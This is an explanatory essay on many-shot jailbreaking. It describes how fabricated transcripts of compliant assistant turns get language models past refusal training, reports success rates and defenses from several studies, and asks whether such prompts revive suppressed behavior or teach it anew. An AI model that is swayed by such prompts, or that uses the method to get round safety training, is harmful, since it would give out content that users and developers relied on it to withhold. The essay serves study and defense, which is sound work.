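# Do many-shot jailbreaks revive latent behavior or teach it anew?

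## What many-shot jailbreaking is

Many-shot jailbreaking is a method of getting a language model past its safety training. The attacker fills the prompt with tens or hundreds of examples in which an assistant does something the model would normally refuse to do, then puts the real request at the end. The model usually still refuses after a handful of examples, but often complies after enough of them. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, named the method and measured it systematically in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024).

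### How a model comes to refuse, and how a prompt can change it

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting each next piece of text from what came before, across an enormous amount of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of document, including kinds nobody wants from an assistant, because the training data contained those too.

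After pretraining, developers train the model for safety by fine-tuning it on examples of acceptable answers or by using reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones. Both methods adjust the weights that pretraining produced. The model then refuses to help with a burglary, for example, but its refusal doesn't show whether safety training erased what the base model could have written about burglary.

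A model's behavior can also change while its weights stay fixed. If a prompt lists several English words, each followed by its French translation, and ends with one more English word, the model will tend to supply the French. This is in-context learning, which *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes as learning from a few examples in the prompt without weight updates. Each example is a demonstration, or "shot", and the paper uses "many-shot" to mean hundreds or thousands of them. The term "learning" doesn't settle whether the model learns anything new. Here the model could probably already translate the words, and the examples may only have indicated which task the user wanted.

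The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, limits how many demonstrations a prompt can hold. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a plain-language account of the research, a typical window at the start of 2023 held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, while some models a little over a year later could take in a million or more. A 4,000-token window is too small for hundreds of full-length questions and answers. The longest prompts Anil and colleagues used for harmful requests ran to nearly 70,000 tokens.

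### The prompt, and two ways of measuring success

A many-shot prompt is an invented transcript of a long conversation between a user and an assistant. Anil and colleagues had a separate "helpful-only" model, tuned to follow instructions but not trained to be harmless, write compliant answers to harmful questions. They shuffled the question-answer pairs, formatted them as conversation turns, added the question they wanted answered, and sent the whole text to the target model as a single query. Ordinary chat websites did not let users insert invented turns, so the plain version of the attack required access to the developer API.

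Shorter versions of the attack were already known. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) listed "few-shot hacking" among jailbreak techniques. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023), Wei, Wang and colleagues raised the attack's success rate against GPT-4 from 1% with five demonstrations to 81% with twenty.

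The obvious way to measure success is to send many such prompts and calculate the share of harmful responses. Anil and colleagues used Claude 2.0 to judge the responses. For harmful requests, they prompted it with about a dozen hand-labeled examples and found it about 98% accurate on 2,000 other hand-labeled cases. For insults, they asked it whether a reply contained anything rude.

Counting has a weakness at the low end. If a model complies once in a thousand attempts, a tester who samples a hundred responses will probably see nothing, and may also see nothing after the rate has risen tenfold. The second measure, the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer, picks up such changes. Anil and colleagues define it as

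NLL = E[ −log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*) ]

Here q₁ to qₙ are the questions in the demonstrations and a₁ to aₙ their answers, q\* is the final question, and a\* is a harmful answer to it that the experimenters chose beforehand. P is the probability the model assigns to that answer given everything before it, and E is an average over many sets of demonstrations and final questions. Lower values mean that the model assigns the harmful answer a higher probability. With natural logarithms, a probability of one in a thousand gives 6.9 and one in a hundred gives 4.6, so the value drops clearly for a tenfold rise that the counting tester may miss. On this measure, the attack strengthens with more demonstrations, following a regular curve called a power law.

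That sensitivity also makes the cause of a change somewhat ambiguous. P is the probability of one particular answer, word for word, and the study's procedure sums the negative log-probabilities of every token in it. If a\* is a long paragraph, the sum can fall because the model has become more likely to comply, or because it has picked up from the demonstrations how long the experimenters' answers usually are and how they tend to begin. Most of the experiments drew the demonstrations and the final pair from the same collection, so they shared a style the model could pick up. Yes/no questions mostly avoid this problem, since the answer is a single word.

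### What the 2024 study tested

Anil and colleagues ran the attack on three sets of questions. The first contained roughly 10,000 harmful requests that the helpful-only model generated from the usage policies of large AI companies. The researchers checked 200 in each of four categories by hand. The second contained yes/no questions from an earlier collection of model evaluations, mainly about psychopathy but also about other malign personality traits such as narcissism and Machiavellianism. The third contained 568 harmless questions that people had written for training a helpful assistant, and the researchers counted the attack as successful when the model replied with insults.

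The insult set tests something different from the other two. A question about Cantonese opera gives a model nothing to refuse, so if the model answers with abuse, any explanation based only on weakened refusal still has to account for where the abuse came from.

Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0. On the personality questions, the group also tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and Mistral 7B, a small model. They left out Google DeepMind's models because those did not expose the probabilities that the second measure needs.

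Their headline claim is that on Claude 2.0 the attack "doesn't work at all with 5 shots" and works consistently with 256. The detailed figures are less tidy. For harmful requests, the share of harmful responses from Claude 2.0 rose as follows:

| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
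| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

In these four columns, the attack can fairly be said to fail at five demonstrations, but not to succeed consistently at higher counts. At 205 demonstrations, the most this table covers, the model still withheld a harmful response to most of the violent or hateful requests. The rates of harmful responses were still climbing at that point, and the researchers saw no plateau, so more demonstrations might have pushed them higher.

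For insults, the headline instead understates the effect of a few demonstrations. Claude 2.0 gave insulting replies more than 50% of the time after around 8 demonstrations, so it is hard to believe that five had no effect, though it took 256 to pass 90%. Some behaviors that the model never shows by default evidently take far fewer demonstrations to elicit than others, but these rates alone do not explain why.

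On the personality questions, about 128 demonstrations were enough to make all five models give the malign answers close to 100% of the time. This is the study's main evidence that the effect is not limited to one company's training. The evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests, because the model only chooses between yes and no, and random guessing would give the malign answer half the time. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) nevertheless treats the attack as a general phenomenon among models of sufficient size and context length, however developers trained them. For requests that call for real harmful content, Anil and colleagues had results only from Claude 2.0. Wei and colleagues partly fill that gap with few-shot attacks, which got harmful answers from GPT-4 and three smaller open models. Ten demonstrations raised the rate for one of the open models, a Llama 2 chat model,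 from 0% to 58%.

The two studies also suggest that safety training clearly doesn't fail at a fixed number of demonstrations. Wei and colleagues' attack succeeded against GPT-4 79% of the time with fifteen demonstrations, while the attack on Claude 2.0 succeeded less than 6% of the time in every category with sixteen. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, requests and judges.

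Some of Anil's co-authors checked the original result by repeating the attack with separate code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for comparing jailbreaks. With 128 demonstrations, they succeeded on 31% of 200 requests to Claude 2.0, while the best earlier attack in HarmBench's tests of that model reached 2%. Combining many-shot prompts with other jailbreaks raised the rate to around 40%. The researchers suspected that their demonstrations lowered these rates, because the categories with the lowest success rates also had the fewest distinct requests to draw on.

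All five models date from 2023 and have since been replaced by newer ones, so these percentages don't describe current systems. Anthropic said when it published the work that it had already put mitigations in place. In the study's most effective defense, the researchers added warnings before and after the incoming prompt, which cut the success rate on deceptive requests with 205 demonstrations from 61% to 2%. The model therefore could still refuse despite the demonstrations, and a short warning was enough to make it do so. Putting demonstrations of refusal at the front lowered the rate only to 54%.

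*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that placing a single demonstration of safe behavior at the end of the prompt substantially reduced the attack's success in experiments on open-weight and commercial models.

### Was the behavior still in the model?

These success rates don't show where the harmful behavior came from. The model may have learned it in pretraining and kept it in its weights, suppressed by safety training until the demonstrations brought it back. Or the model may have learned it from the demonstrations themselves, as it might learn a made-up code or an unfamiliar format.

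Researchers have described many-shot jailbreaking both as reviving latent behavior and as teaching it anew. Wei and colleagues model a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, a harmful one with weight λ and a safe one with weight 1 − λ. They argue that safety training makes λ small but cannot make it exactly zero, because language is complex and the training data contains toxic material. In this account, harmful demonstrations tilt the output back towards the harmful source, reviving behavior that was never fully removed. But their theory assumes this mixture, and the success rates they report do not test it against the alternative. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* instead likens the prompt's effect to fine-tuning that takes place while the model processes the text, which sounds much more like teaching. As late as June 2026, *What Do Safety-Aligned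 LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* was still investigating whether the model takes such examples as evidence of a general tendency to comply or of something more specific about whether to answer harmful requests.

The choice of models to test is part of the difficulty. Every model in the 2024 study was pretrained on large collections of text, which very likely included insults and accounts of crime. A successful attack on one of these models cannot show what the same prompt would do to a model trained without such text.

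The answer affects how developers should judge whether safety training worked. They commonly check by sending harmful requests and counting refusals. If demonstrations revive stored behavior, a model could refuse every request in that check and still retain all of the behavior, which some other prompt or a little further training might bring back. Many-shot prompts would then be a useful way to test for what training left behind. If demonstrations teach the behavior, the same prompt could work even on a model from which training had erased it, so the attack's success would not be evidence that the erasure had failed. Removing knowledge from the weights would not be enough to prevent the attack, and developers would also have to restrict what a model can learn from its prompt. Anil and colleagues warn that this may be hard to do without damaging the in-context learning that makes long prompts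 useful.

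## The two readings and what each predicts

A successful attack shows that the harmful behavior survived safety training only if several premises hold, and one of them is much weaker than the rest.

### From a successful attack to surviving behavior

With insults as the behavior, the argument runs as follows:

1. The base model could insult people.
2. After safety training, the model does not insult a user who asks an ordinary question.
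3. When many demonstrations of insulting replies come before the question, the model does insult the user.
4. The prompt changes no weights, so the insults must come from the weights as safety training left them, from the demonstrations, or from both.
5. The demonstrations did not supply the behavior.
6. Therefore the behavior was still in the weights after safety training.

The first four premises are fairly safe, but the claim that the demonstrations did not supply the behavior is doubtful. A standard many-shot prompt consists almost entirely of demonstrations of that behavior. In most of the experiments by Anil and colleagues, the model had just read up to several hundred examples of what the researchers were testing for.

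The weights stay fixed during a many-shot jailbreak, but that doesn't show the behavior was already there, because a model may be able to pick up a behavior from the prompt without already having it. Suppose a prompt lists fifty animals and marks each one 7 if it lives in the sea and 4 if it lives on land. To mark the next animal correctly, a model must already know where animals live and how to continue a pattern, but it need not have stored the rule about 7 and 4. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) found that large models can pick up arbitrary labels of this kind.

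*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) discusses a proof that a relatively small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) can approximate any continuous function when given the right prompt, without having memorized the possible functions in its weights. If ordinary models had this property, a prompt could produce practically any behavior, and we couldn't infer from a successful attack what the weights held beforehand. But the proof needs hand-built weights and unrealistically long prompts, and Anwar and colleagues caution that ordinary training may not produce such a model.

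The new-learning reading allows that the old behavior may have survived safety training. It holds only that the demonstrations would have produced the behavior whether or not it had survived, so a successful jailbreak doesn't show that it did.

### Knowledge, willingness and manner

"The behavior" is also too coarse a term for many of these experiments. When a model explains how to open a lock without a key, it supplies facts about locks, answers instead of refusing, and uses a particular tone, length and layout. The demonstrations may be responsible for only some of these features.

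Knowledge is the easiest to trace. The demonstrations in a typical prompt answer other questions, so if the final answer contains accurate facts that neither appear in the prompt nor follow from it, the model must have had them already. Anil and colleagues raise the case of an attacker who wants help with a biological weapon but has no material on the subject to put in the demonstrations, so the attacker didn't teach the model whatever it then provides.

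So the revival reading is very probably right about knowledge. Anwar and colleagues state as a general finding that safety-tuned models "retain undesirable capabilities and knowledge". But the success rates provide little evidence about knowledge, because Anil and colleagues used what they call a refusal classifier for harmful requests, and a model can avoid refusing while giving instructions that would never work.

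The manner of an answer is at the other extreme, because the demonstrations show it directly. If every demonstrated answer is a numbered list of six steps, the model can copy the layout even if it has stored nothing about harmful lists. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) find in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that, in simplified models of fine-tuning, learning a format produces a short burst of early improvement, separate from learning to do the task. Something similar could happen early in a many-shot prompt.

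That leaves willingness, on which the two readings do conflict. The demonstrations may bring back the base model's tendency to continue any transcript, including one in which someone answers a dangerous question. Or they may teach the model that the assistant in this particular transcript answers everything. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* examines willingness using prompts that mix harmful and harmless examples.

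Tests differ in how much they depend on knowledge and manner. A yes/no question about personality requires almost no knowledge and leaves little room for manner, while insults are almost entirely a matter of manner. So in a single attack, the model could draw its facts from pretraining and its layout from the prompt, and the source of its willingness could still be unknown. The question of whether "the behavior" was revived would then have no single answer.

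### Who has argued for each reading

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) give the clearest version of the revival reading in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They ask whether training after pretraining changes only a model's priors, meaning the weight it gives each kind of behavior before seeing any demonstrations, or also what it knows about each kind. They compare a Llama 3.1 base model with its instruction-tuned version and conclude that alignment training lowered the prior on harmful behavior but left the model just as able to learn it from a prompt.

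Even this statement mixes the language of revival and learning. Arora and colleagues credit several earlier works, including Xhonneux et al. (2024), with showing that in-context learning allows "re-learning" of behavior that fine-tuning had suppressed. The word fits either reading, because to relearn something is to learn again what one once knew.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), which covers models that take images as well as text, treats in-context learning as inference over latent behaviors and explicitly not as a parameter update. Its theory starts from this view, so the paper should count more as a statement of the revival reading than as evidence for it.

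On the other side, *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* compares the attack to fine-tuning and attributes it to a harmful drift in the model's internal representations. The philosopher Raphaël Millière had already made this comparison in *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023), which describes in-context learning as a form of "virtual fine-tuning" that can force a model to "unlearn" its alignment. In the same paragraph, he cites evidence that real fine-tuning only skews the model's inference of which task to perform, without erasing older abilities, and that prompts can recover those abilities. The process he describes therefore resembles teaching but brings back something the model had already learned.

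Even if a long prompt works exactly like fine-tuning, it doesn't follow that the prompt teaches the model something new. Donoway and colleagues stress that fine-tuning sometimes elicits an ability that pretraining left in the model and sometimes adds one. Millière cites a case in which fine-tuning on 100 harmful question-answer pairs was enough to make a model break its rules on more than 99% of new test questions. A hundred pairs could hardly have contained the answers to all those questions, so the training must have drawn heavily on what the model had already learned.

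Anwar and colleagues describe a similar split in research on in-context learning in general. In one theory, a model matches the prompt to patterns it learned in training, while in the other it runs a learning procedure of its own on the examples. The first theory fits better with the revival reading and the second with the new-learning reading, but Anwar and colleagues judge that neither yet explains the full range of what models do.

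### A third possibility: refusal simply weakens

Both readings so far give the demonstrations an important role, but on the weakened-refusal reading, their content hardly matters. A very long prompt would make refusal unreliable, and when refusal failed, the model would answer the request as it would any other.

This could happen if a model learned to refuse mainly in short conversations and the habit carried over poorly to prompts hundreds of times longer. Consistent with this, Anwar and colleagues report that a fine-tuned model's next-word predictions differ from its base model's mostly early in a text, and that the gap tends to shrink as more context becomes available. But a smaller average gap doesn't by itself show that the model will fail to refuse.

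If this reading is correct, the demonstrations did not supply the behavior, which is the premise the argument for survival was missing. But the argument then shows only that the model kept its facts about locks and its general habit of answering questions. The model needs no stored tendency to cause harm. The reading also explains only willingness, not the insults. It may well be true alongside either of the other readings.

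### Predictions that could separate the readings

All three readings predict that the attack gets stronger with more demonstrations, because more demonstrations also make a longer prompt. The main result of the 2024 study therefore can't distinguish between them. The table gives more specific predictions for a pure form of each reading. Its last column shows which readings a test can't distinguish because they predict the same outcome.

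| Test | Revival | New learning | Weakened refusal | Readings that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shots needed, compared with a matched model that never had the behavior | Fewer | About the same number | Only length matters, and the matched model never shows the behavior | None |
| Behavior with no precedent in pretraining | Demonstrations fail | Demonstrations succeed if there are enough of them | Long prompts fail | Revival and weakened refusal |
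| Topics missing from the demonstrations | The behavior spreads as widely as it did in the base model | It spreads as far as the variety of the demonstrations allows | It spreads to everything the model normally refuses | All three, if the demonstrations are varied |
| Harmless or meaningless filler of equal length | Little effect | Little effect | As much effect as harmful demonstrations | Revival and new learning |
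| More safety training | More shots needed, with each further shot about as effective as before | The same | Little change unless the training includes long prompts | Revival and new learning |
| Changes inside the model | Patterns from the base model return | Patterns specific to the prompt appear | The signal for refusal fades, with filler too | All three, if researchers measure only the refusal signal |

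The row on safety training is the easiest to misread, because both readings predict that more safety training will delay the attack without slowing it down once it starts working. On the latent-behavior reading, the training lowers the model's prior on the behavior but leaves the behavior itself intact. On the new-learning reading, the training moves the model further from the behavior, so the attack needs more demonstrations. Each demonstration should still help about as much as before, unless the training also damages the model's general ability to learn from examples.

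Results on topics missing from the demonstrations are ambiguous. A model that answers questions about fraud after seeing demonstrations about weapons and drugs may have recovered a broad willingness to answer harmful questions, or it may have inferred that willingness from the varied examples. Narrow demonstrations are more informative, because if examples from one topic alone unlocked everything the model normally refuses, the result would be hard to explain as new learning.

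Testing harmless filler of the same length is informative mainly if the filler has no effect. That result would be strong evidence against the pure weakened-refusal reading, but it wouldn't help decide between revival and new learning. Meaningless text is a cleaner test than harmless demonstrations, in which an assistant helpfully answers ordinary questions, because those demonstrations also show an assistant complying and might revive or teach a general willingness to comply.

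If demonstrations taught a model something without precedent, that would undermine the general claim that they never supply the behavior. It wouldn't show that they taught the model to produce insults, which do have precedents. The comparison in the first row is the most useful one for that question.

### Does every learner need a prior?

A skeptic might object that the contrast between reviving and teaching is empty, because no finite set of examples picks out a single rule. Twenty rude answers fit both "always be rude" and "be rude until the twenty-first question", so a model that settles on the first rule must have favored it before reading the prompt. Likewise, in probability theory, evidence multiplies a prior and so can never raise a prior of zero. The skeptic would conclude that any behavior demonstrations can produce must already have had some weight in the model, and that so-called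 new learning is only revival from a lower starting point.

Pan and colleagues distinguish task recognition, in which a model uses examples to identify a task it already knows, from task learning, in which it learns a new mapping. But in discussing the limits of their work, they acknowledge that a model given unfamiliar labels might be mapping them back to concepts from pretraining, and that this could count as an advanced form of task recognition.

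Every learner does need a prior, but the objection defines "latent" too broadly. By its standard, the rule about 7 and 4 was also latent in the model, as was any other behavior that a prompt could produce, whatever the model's training had been. Developers couldn't then use the term to judge whether safety training had worked. They need to know whether it still makes a difference that the model once learned this behavior.

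### Measuring latency by savings

Memory researchers classically distinguish latent memory from new learning by measuring how quickly people relearn material. A person who can't recall a list may still relearn it faster than someone who never saw it, and the time saved is evidence of memory that a recall test misses. Researchers already use this measure on neural networks. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey of methods for removing data from trained models, describes "relearn time" as the number of training epochs a model needs to regain its old accuracy on data it was supposed to forget. A short relearn time suggests that the model still had the information. *Lost but not erased* (2026) similarly retrains speech models on a forgotten language and counts the steps they need to reach a set accuracy.

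*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) shows why the choice of comparison matters. The experiment used a small language model and 576 invented facts. One version of the model learned the correct facts. A control version saw the same names, possible answers and sentence formats but never the link between a name and its answer, and a third version learned wrong answers to the same questions. All three then trained on unrelated new facts, which made the old ones harder to elicit, before Zhou retrained them on the correct answers. The version that had first learned the correct facts recovered them faster than the control learned them. In a rough secondary comparison, prior learning saved about 18% of the updates. The version that had learned wrong answers had no detectable advantage, so practice at answering those questions doesn't seem to explain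 the result.

The same definition can be carried over from weight updates to prompts. Let N be the smallest number of demonstrations at which a model shows a behavior in at least half its replies. Then

savings = (N_control − N_suppressed) / N_control

where the suppressed model had the behavior before safety training and the control never did. A behavior is latent, in this sense, if the two models are alike by default but the savings are clearly above zero. Both models have priors, so the skeptic's point no longer causes trouble. The definition is still an extension of Zhou's work, which concerned retraining, and a behavior that is quick to retrain need not be quick to demonstrate.

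Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer pretrains two models that are identical except that the control's training text contains no conversations in which someone answers a question with an insult. Both models then go through the same safety training, after which neither insults anyone by default. The developer gives them the same many-shot prompts and counts insulting replies:

| Demonstrations (invented data) | Suppressed model | Control |
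|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 15% | 2% |
| 16 | 50% | 12% |
| 64 | 85% | 50% |
| 256 | 97% | 93% |

The suppressed model reaches 50% at 16 demonstrations and the control at 64, so the savings are (64 − 16) / 64, or 75%. The behavior was latent in the suppressed model, but the demonstrations also taught it to the control, which had never had it. By 256 demonstrations the two models are nearly indistinguishable. Most of the information about what safety training left behind therefore comes from the short prompts. Testing only the suppressed model, with only the longest prompt, would show a 97% success rate and reveal almost nothing about this. Zhou likewise found that prior learning helped most early in retraining, and that its advantage faded as all the models approached full recovery.

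If the control had also reached 50% at 16 demonstrations, the savings would be zero and new learning would be a sufficient explanation. If the control had stayed at 0% throughout, demonstrations alone could not produce the behavior within that range, and the argument from a successful attack would be much stronger. To check for weakened refusal, the developer would need another run with harmless text of equal length.

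A threshold of 50% is arbitrary and ignores most of the curve. Donoway and colleagues' measure for fine-tuning, excess description length, uses all of it:

EDL = Σᵢ [ℓᵢ₋₁ − L_final]

Here ℓᵢ₋₁ is the model's loss on training example i just before it trains on that example, and L_final is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Loss is the negative log-probability of the correct answer, so the sum measures how much predictive information the model absorbed from the training data. A similar sum over the demonstrations in a prompt would be smaller if they revive a latent behavior than if they teach a new one, provided the model starts out equally unlikely to show the behavior in both cases.

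These measures are reliable only if the control is well designed. If the developer removed every insulting word from the control's pretraining data, the control might learn slowly because it lacked the vocabulary, and the savings would overstate how much of the behavior had survived. As in Zhou's design, the control's pretraining data should include the same words in dictionaries and news reports, but never as replies to a question. Zhou's models hadn't fully forgotten the facts when retraining began, so he had to adjust for the remaining difference. For insults, the developer should likewise compare the models' starting points, using negative log-likelihoods as well as counts.

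For harmful requests, the control model must also keep the relevant knowledge. A model that has never read about locks will fail to explain how to open one even if it complies with the request, so comparing it with a suppressed model would mostly measure the difference in their knowledge of locks.

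## Revival explained as Bayesian inference

If many-shot jailbreaks revive latent behavior, they do so without changing any weights. The most developed explanation of how this happens is Bayesian. On this account, a pretrained model can continue text in many ways, and the prompt is evidence about which of them fits. Safety training makes harmful continuations improbable at first, and demonstrations of harmful behavior make them probable again.

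### Inferring the kind of document

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, began by observing that ordinary documents follow a pattern. A short biography typically gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such a text well, a model must infer from the opening sentences what kind of document it is reading. The paper calls the kind of document a latent concept because the text doesn't name it.

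Now suppose a prompt lists several people with their nationalities and ends with one more name. As a document this is odd, since real biographies don't jump to a new person after every nationality. But each entry is still evidence for the biography pattern, so the model supplies the last person's nationality. In symbols,

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over all the concepts the model has learned. The last factor is the posterior, the probability of a concept after the model has read the prompt. If the demonstrations push nearly all of the posterior onto one concept, the model answers as that concept dictates.

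Xie and colleagues prove that such a model's predictions become as accurate as possible with enough demonstrations, provided that each demonstration gives more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between demonstrations obscure. The proof assumes that the model reproduces its pretraining distribution exactly, and that the prompt's concept was in the pretraining data and has a prior above zero. The theory therefore covers only the retrieval of something the model already has.

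They also trained small models on synthetic text from five concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a symbol at each step. Accuracy rose with longer demonstrations and with more of them, up to 64. More demonstrations did not help when the training text came from a single concept. Nor did they help when the text contained every possible transition between symbols in random order, so variety alone was not enough.

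Demonstrations drawn from five new concepts also failed. The revival reading predicts this failure for behavior with no precedent in pretraining, but the model tested had only four layers and was trained on only five concepts. A much larger model might handle some new concepts by recombining familiar parts, as Xie and colleagues suggest.

### How the evidence adds up

For a jailbreak, we can reduce the possible behaviors to two. Let H be answering harmful requests and S be refusing them. Before any demonstrations, the model gives each a prior probability, and the ratio p(H) / p(S) is the prior odds. By Bayes' rule, a set of demonstrations D changes the odds as follows:

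p(H | D) / p(S | D) = [p(H) / p(S)] × [p(D | H) / p(D | S)]

The last ratio compares how probable the demonstrations are under each behavior. If the demonstrations are independent of each other once the behavior is fixed, this ratio is the product of the ratios for the single demonstrations. If each of those has the same value r, then after n demonstrations

posterior odds = prior odds × rⁿ

The log odds are linear in the number of demonstrations, n, because each demonstration adds log r. The odds are even when n = log(1 / prior odds) / log r.

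Suppose the prior odds of the harmful behavior are 1:100 and each demonstration is twice as probable under H as under S. Six demonstrations multiply the odds by 64 and seven by 128, so the harmful behavior becomes more likely than not at the seventh. If safety training cuts the prior odds a thousandfold, to 1:100,000, about ten more demonstrations undo the cut, because ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024.

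| Demonstrations (invented data) | Probability of H, prior odds 1 to 100 | Probability of H, prior odds 1 to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.001% |
| 4 | 14% | 0.02% |
| 7 | 56% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 91% | 1.0% |
| 14 | 99% | 14% |
| 17 | Over 99.9% | 57% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 91% |

The thousandfold cut moves the curve ten demonstrations to the right without changing its shape. Without demonstrations, compliance would fall from one reply in a hundred to one in a hundred thousand, but an attacker would need only seventeen demonstrations instead of seven. A millionfold cut would add only about twenty.

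Safety training could also lower r. If it left the prior odds at 1 to 100 but lowered the ratio from 2 to 1.2, the odds would become even after 26 demonstrations. At a ratio of 1, the demonstrations would be no more typical of H than of S, so the odds would never change. A model that had lost the harmful behavior altogether would have a ratio of 1. In the Bayesian account, then, a behavior survived training if its prior fell but the model can still distinguish it from other behaviors and produce it.

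### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this reasoning into a general result about safety training. Like Wei and colleagues, they write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of two parts:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved component, P₊ the well-behaved one, and α is the prior of the bad component. A scoring function rates any sentence from −1 (very bad behavior) to +1 (very good). The theorem states that, for any small margin ε, there is a prompt of

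(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences after which the model's average score falls below γ + ε. Here γ is a negative number that caps the average score of the bad component, and β measures how much evidence each sentence provides. It plays the role of log r in the worked example. However small α is, a finite prompt is enough, and its length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

The result assumes that the weight α is above zero and that the bad component keeps behaving badly after any prompt. It also assumes that, in text drawn from the bad component, each new sentence favors that component over the good one by more than β on average, however long the text already is. The theorem covers only the next sentence the model writes, so the model could still return to good behavior later in a longer answer.

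A distribution can always be split into two parts, as Wolf and colleagues point out, and a language model gives nearly any string some tiny probability. The substantial assumption is therefore that one part is a coherent bad behavior, distinct enough from the rest for evidence to keep favoring it. The theorem shows what follows if safety training leaves such a component behind, but it can't show that safety training does so. The proof also doesn't depend on whether the component came from pretraining.

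The paper extends the theorem to some common defenses. A fixed safety instruction at the start lengthens the prompt an attacker needs roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. Generating many answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only a logarithmic amount. In a real conversation, the model's early refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more. A many-shot prompt avoids this because the assistant never refuses in its invented transcript.

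For Meta's Llama models and behaviors such as disagreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) lies between 18 and 30, which puts the prior between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. They put β between 5 and 20. With the lowest value in each range and ε at 0.1, the formula gives fewer than five sentences.

Actual jailbreaks need much more text. A β of 5 means that each sentence multiplies the odds by about 150, and sixteen demonstrations that strong would overwhelm any prior in that range. Yet with sixteen demonstrations, Anil and colleagues got harmful answers from Claude 2.0 less than 6% of the time. The models and behaviors differ, but the gap suggests that ordinary demonstrations provide far less evidence than the sentences in these estimates, or that their evidence isn't simply additive.

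The experiment tests the theory only indirectly. Nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so the researchers made a stand-in by fine-tuning a Llama 2 chat model to be disagreeable. They then fed text sampled from the stand-in to the original chat model. Within a few sentences, the original's predictions approached the stand-in's and its answers became disagreeable, at about the prompt length the theory predicted. But the stand-in came from fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show that the original model already contained this component. A prompt that taught the behavior could have produced the same convergence.

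When Wolf and colleagues repeated the experiment with the pretrained model, their estimate of β was about five times smaller than for the chat model. They conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of safety training, lowers the prior on bad behavior but makes that behavior easier to distinguish from the rest. In the worked example, a fivefold increase in the evidence per shot would raise the ratio from 2 to 32. The odds would then pass 1 to 1 at the fourth demonstration, earlier than before the training, despite the thousandfold cut in the prior.

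### A scaling law with separate terms for prior and knowledge

To measure a model's prior on a behavior separately from its knowledge of it, Arora and colleagues derive a formula from Bayes' rule. It gives the probability of the next demonstrated answer after n demonstrations:

p(n) = [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn)]

The demonstrated behavior has prior ρ⁺, and the alternatives together have prior ρ⁻. P⁺ is the probability of a demonstrated answer given the demonstrated behavior, and P⁻ is the probability of that answer given the alternatives. K is an efficiency coefficient that lets a long demonstration count as more than one unit of evidence and a vague one as less.

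The whole expression is a weighted average of P⁺ and P⁻, with the posterior probabilities as weights. Each demonstration multiplies the odds by (P⁺/P⁻)^K, which is the ratio r from the worked example. If P⁺ is 0.8, P⁻ is 0.4 and K is 1, then r is 2. With prior odds of 1 to 100, the probability of the demonstrated answer starts at about 0.40 and rises towards 0.80 as demonstrations accumulate.

Researchers estimate the law's parameters by fitting it to measured probabilities. A lower ρ⁺ means the model needs more demonstrations to reach the same ceiling. A lower P⁺ means the ceiling is lower, which Arora and colleagues interpret as a loss of knowledge about the task.

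The derivation treats all demonstrations of a behavior as identical and ties some of the unobserved probabilities together to reduce the number of parameters. The full law for M behaviors would have M² + M parameters, but only M of the probabilities appear directly in the data, and the others are easily overfitted, according to the paper. The simplified law has 3M + 1 parameters.

### Toy models trained on five known processes

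To check whether the parameters represent what they are supposed to, Arora and colleagues needed models whose true priors they knew. They trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers, the largest with about 114 million parameters, on Xie and colleagues' synthetic data, with equal shares of text from five hidden Markov models. Only transformers with at least three layers learned from demonstrations.

The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal across the five processes, as they should have been. Longer demonstrations produced a higher K, which makes sense because they contain more information. These checks give some reason to trust the law on models of this kind.

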